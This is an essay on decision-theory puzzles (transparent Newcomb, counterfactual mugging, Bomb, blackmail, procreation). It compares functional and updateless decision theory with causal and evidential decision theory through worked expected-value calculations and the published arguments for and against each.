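By the time Ruth has to drink the toxin, she knows whether she has the money. She would be in a similar position in Newcomb's problem if both boxes were transparent. Before choosing, she would see what the Predictor had forecast, so she could learn nothing more about the contents from her choice.

### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 book, the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it expects Ruth to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. Schwarz states the problem more loosely, with a demon who forecasts one-boxing or two-boxing. If Ruth were disposed to take both boxes when she sees the million and only one when she doesn't, every such forecast would be wrong. Drescher's rule avoids this problem because it concerns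 only what she would do if she saw both boxes full, even if she never does.

Suppose Ruth sees the million. Taking only the second box gets her $1,000,000, and taking both gets her $1,001,000. A causalist takes both, as usual, and now an evidentialist does too. In the standard problem, an evidentialist leaves the $1,000 because doing so is evidence that the second box is full. Here she can already see that it is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A good Predictor foresees that followers of either theory will take both boxes, so they usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

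A follower of FDT sets the output of her decision function for the case where she sees a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. At 99% accuracy, the values are

leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000q = $990,000 + $10q

taking it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000q = $10,010 + $990q

so she leaves it. If the second box is empty she takes both, since the Predictor's rule doesn't depend on what she does in that case. So q is 1, and the two values are $990,010 and $11,000.

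It is strange for her to consider a possibility in which the million dollars isn't there while she is looking at it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that her present thoughts are what her decision function does when given the observation "full". The Predictor has already worked through those thoughts. If they end in "take both", the Predictor probably left the box empty, so she never had the chance to act on them.

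Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the fare is the $1,000 she has in the bank.

| Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the city and pays | Sees the million and leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches the city and doesn't pay | Sees the million and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Dies in the desert with $1,000 in the bank | Sees an empty box and takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

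Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, perhaps because they would feel they owed her something. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the way the stories are told also influences these choices, and they distrust intuitions so easily swayed. Someone who cares only about money and survival has no better reason to pay the driver than to leave the $1,000.

### Acts and policies

The usual way to use an observation is to discard the possibilities it rules out and then choose the best act for those that remain. One could instead choose a whole policy before seeing anything, and then carry out whichever part applies. The expected value of a policy π is

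EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · u(o, π)

where the sum runs over the possible observations. P(o | π) is the probability of observing o for someone with that policy, and u(o, π) is what she can then expect to get.

The two methods ordinarily agree. If her policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, and what she gets after an observation depends only on what she does then, she can find the best policy by picking the best act for each observation separately. With transparent boxes, the first condition fails because her policy affects whether she sees a million.

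A policy chosen in advance can still take later evidence into account. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich after tasting both. He used to think he preferred avocado, but now he prefers hummus. He worries that he would have to take the avocado under a theory that evaluates choices by his earlier beliefs. Demski replies that even by those beliefs, the best policy is to take whichever sandwich he turns out to like.

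Demski is describing *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. An agent following UDT always chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to her *prior*, the probabilities she had before making any observations. Demski treats FDT as an umbrella term and UDT as a more definite example of what FDT's supporters want. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a formal version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies, though they say the difference doesn't matter for the cases in their paper.

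### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a Predictor who never lies tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Your decision has no other consequences.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value |
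| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Your policy here affects what you get on heads, through what you would have done on tails, but it doesn't affect the coin. If the Predictor is right with probability R, paying is the better policy when 5,000R − 50 > 5,000(1 − R), which simplifies to R > 0.505.

Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying.

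Paying the mugger is harder to accept than leaving the $1,000. Someone who leaves the $1,000 at least has a million dollars, while someone who pays the mugger ends up $100 poorer and would have got the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment compares how you do by keeping it with how you would have done without it. Leaving the $1,000 passes, because without that disposition you would probably have found an empty box. Paying after tails fails, because without the disposition to pay you would still have your $100. But if you use this test, the Predictor gives you nothing on heads, so the test costs you $4,950 on average.

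In a symmetrical version of the game, the Predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. People who always pay make $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse get nothing. The advantage of paying here doesn't show that one should ignore how the coin landed, because an evidentialist might pay too. You haven't yet seen whether you will get the $10,000, and paying now is a good sign that you would have paid on the other side.

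Supporters of UDT also have to say how far back the prior goes. Suppose there is another Predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. If a share p of the Predictors you might meet are muggers and the rest are of this other kind, being disposed to pay is better only when

4,950p > 10,000(1 − p), or p > 0.669.

In Nesov's story, you learn which Predictor you have met, just as you learn how the coin landed. If you should ignore the coin's result when choosing a policy, it isn't obvious why you may consider which Predictor you met. A follower of UDT can answer that she uses whatever prior she started with, but then we can't tell from the story alone whether she should pay.

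### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for leaving the $1,000 in full view of the million.

*Precommitment.* With enough notice, causalists and evidentialists would both bind themselves to leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that it is also rational to act as if one had done so, which avoids the trouble and expense of binding. A causalist will reply, as usual, that a commitment is worth paying for only until the Predictor has examined her. An evidentialist might pay for one until she looks in the box, provided that the Predictor could have foreseen her commitment, because making it would be evidence that the box is full. So on each theory the commitment stops being worth making at some point, and the argument assumes that this is a mistake.

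Economists generally hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. But an evidentialist would pay to avoid seeing the outcome here, just as she would pay not to look inside the opaque box in the standard problem. Followers of FDT have no reason to, because they act as they would have committed themselves to act.

In this case, the argument is a problem for evidentialists but not for causalists. A causalist takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so by her own standards she loses nothing by looking. The blindfold helps an evidentialist only if the Predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it. Under Drescher's rule, the Predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw a full box. She would then take both boxes, so the second box is probably empty even if she wears the blindfold.

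The principle about information is also less secure when other people respond to what you know. A hostage is safer if her kidnapper knows that she hasn't seen his face, so it isn't irrational for her to look away. A hostage who follows FDT might be safe even if she looked, provided the kidnapper could tell that she would keep quiet. This advantage comes from his ability to read her disposition.

*Utility.* Yudkowsky and Soares think this argument gives the other two "their teeth". If 1,000 followers of FDT and 1,000 causalists face the transparent boxes, and the Predictor is right about 99% of each group, the results are:

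| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followers of FDT | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Causalists | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Schwarz answers that which group does better depends on how one measures success. Among people who see a full box, causalists get $1,000 more than followers of FDT, while the two groups do equally well among people who see an empty one. The followers of FDT are richer only because more of them see a full box.

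MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never specify the point in time from which they measure expected utility. Demski answers that they should measure it by the prior for the decision problem. This makes their claim precise and true, but true only because UDT is defined as the theory that chooses the best policy according to the prior. A critic who rejects that standard has no reason to be persuaded. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* accepts that one-boxers are better off on average, but says that a decision theory should tell us what is rational, not what kind of agent to be.

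### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT uses a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead Predictor simulated you to find out which you would take. If it expected you to take Right, it put a bomb in Left that will burn you slowly to death if you take Left. If it expected you to take Left, it left that box empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. You can see a bomb in Left, and the Predictor left a note explaining that it expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your choices again.

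CDT and EDT tell you to pay the $100. FDT tells you to take Left. To see why, let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as dying this way. Being disposed to take Left costs you D/10²⁴ on average, and being disposed to take Right costs you $100. Left is the better policy when

D/10²⁴ < 100, or D < 10²⁶.

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* supposes that you value your life at $1,000,000. The average cost of taking Left is then a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

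The post says that pointing to the bomb is like telling the hitchhiker that she is already in town. Demski compares the objection to a gambler who takes a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the gambler and the passengers learned the outcome only after they had acted, while you know about the bomb when you can still take the other box, so you are more like a gambler who has lost and could walk away without paying.

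A better reply is that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw in Left. If it saw an empty box, the Predictor learned nothing about how you respond to a bomb, so the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. UDT then gives the same advice as MacAskill. Bomb is a counterexample to UDT only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb.

But if it did, you might be the simulation. One commenter argues that you almost certainly are and should therefore take Left. I think this is only half right, because the probabilities depend on your disposition. If you are disposed to take Left, the real you hardly ever sees a bomb, so if you see one, you are almost certainly simulated. If you are disposed to take Right, both the simulation and the real you see one, so the chance you are real is about half, which is far too high to risk burning to death for $100.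 So this argument supports taking Left only if you already expect to take it.

Like Neal's argument about simulations, it assumes that you care about the other version of yourself. A commenter who is otherwise sympathetic to UDT concedes that the theory can't accommodate people who don't care, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not for building AIs, which needn't be selfish in this way.

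Another commenter suspects that the horror of burning to death distorts our judgement, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the Predictor less accurate. If the Predictor is wrong 1% of the time, being disposed to take Left costs $10 on average, compared with $100 for Right. But once you have read the note, taking Left costs $1,000 and taking Right costs $100, and I expect most people would still take Right.

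### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. CDT and EDT both satisfy this principle, because when only one state is possible, U(A) and V(A) both equal u(A, K). FDT violates it in Bomb and with the transparent boxes. MacAskill says that a similar principle would cover near certainty, for anyone who thinks we should never be completely certain of anything about the world.

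Several commenters replied that the principle also forbids paying the driver once you are in the city. That is a good reason to reject the principle if you are sure paying is rational. MacAskill isn't sure of this, since he can say refusing is the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who pays.

A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers a milder case. A Predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, but if you win, it pays only if it predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Being willing to pay is worth 50 cents on average, compared with nothing if you are unwilling. Once you have lost, though, you know for certain that paying will cost you $1, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should back out. This case is more persuasive than counterfactual mugging because you agreed to the bet, but that agreement may itself give you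 a reason to pay that has nothing to do with the Predictor.

Demski would accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for someone who was certain from the beginning. But in Bomb, the Predictor's error rate implies that things could have gone differently, and he thinks those other outcomes still count. He thinks a decision problem should specify how people get into it, whereas MacAskill starts from the moment you are looking at the bomb. So Guaranteed Payoffs is not a neutral test, because under it, only your present information matters, which supporters of FDT deny. I still find the principle much more plausible than anything offered against it, at least as a rule for someone with a bomb in front of her.

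### Blackmail

In Schwarz's Blackmail case, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands.

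Whether refusing blackmail is the better policy depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who wants $1,000 and has a program that, once run, will publish a secret unless the victim pays. Publication would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each, so she runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay. Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. People disposed to pay lose $1,000, and people disposed to refuse lose $1,000,000e on average, so refusing is the better policy when e < 0.001. If e is 0.0009, for example, refusing costs $900 on average. A follower of FDT then refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000.

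If the demand were $1 and the damage the same, e would have to be less than one in a million. A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that FDT therefore recommends paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz agreed, but pointed out that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1.

Another reader argued that followers of FDT do worse only in situations that are impossible if the blackmailer is infallible and rare if she isn't. Schwarz would rather compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He thinks selfish causalists generally do better by that measure, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. He sees the choice as one between paying and ruin, and writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," whereas a follower of FDT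 treats not being blackmailed as a possible outcome of the choice.

Gauthier's test supports Schwarz's view here. If you receive a demand despite being disposed to refuse, the disposition has done you no good, so you should pay. But a blackmailer who knows you reason this way will expect you to pay and send the demand.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, FDT recommends that a woman have children even though doing so will make her miserable, because her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT's defenders reply that causal decision theorists would rarely exist if their fathers had decided the same way.

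One of Schwarz's readers thinks the story is incoherent. If the father's own existence didn't depend on how he decided, he had no reason to have children he would regret. If it did, the same question arises about the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on his own decision. Schwarz replies that he said only that the agent has reason to believe the father faced the same choice, not that the father really did.

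The objection can still change what FDT recommends. Take the figures that *Defending Functional Decision Theory* uses, with a happy life worth $1,000,000, a miserable one worth $100,000, and a father who matches his child's choice with probability 0.99. Let c be the agent's credence that her existence didn't depend on this choice at all. The values are

no children: $1,000,000c + $10,000(1 − c)

children: $100,000c + $99,000(1 − c)

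and not having children is better when c is above about 0.09. So even a modest doubt about whether her father's situation was really like hers is enough for FDT to let her have the happy life.

If she has no such doubt, the defence of FDT is weaker here than in the other cases. A commenter on the defence points out that, since she already exists, the argument seems to require her to care about how many possible versions of the world contain her. We can imagine you choosing a policy for Bomb before you opened your eyes, but she could not have committed herself to anything before she was conceived. The hitchhiker in the city is also paying for something she already has, but she was able to make the deal beforehand, in the desert.
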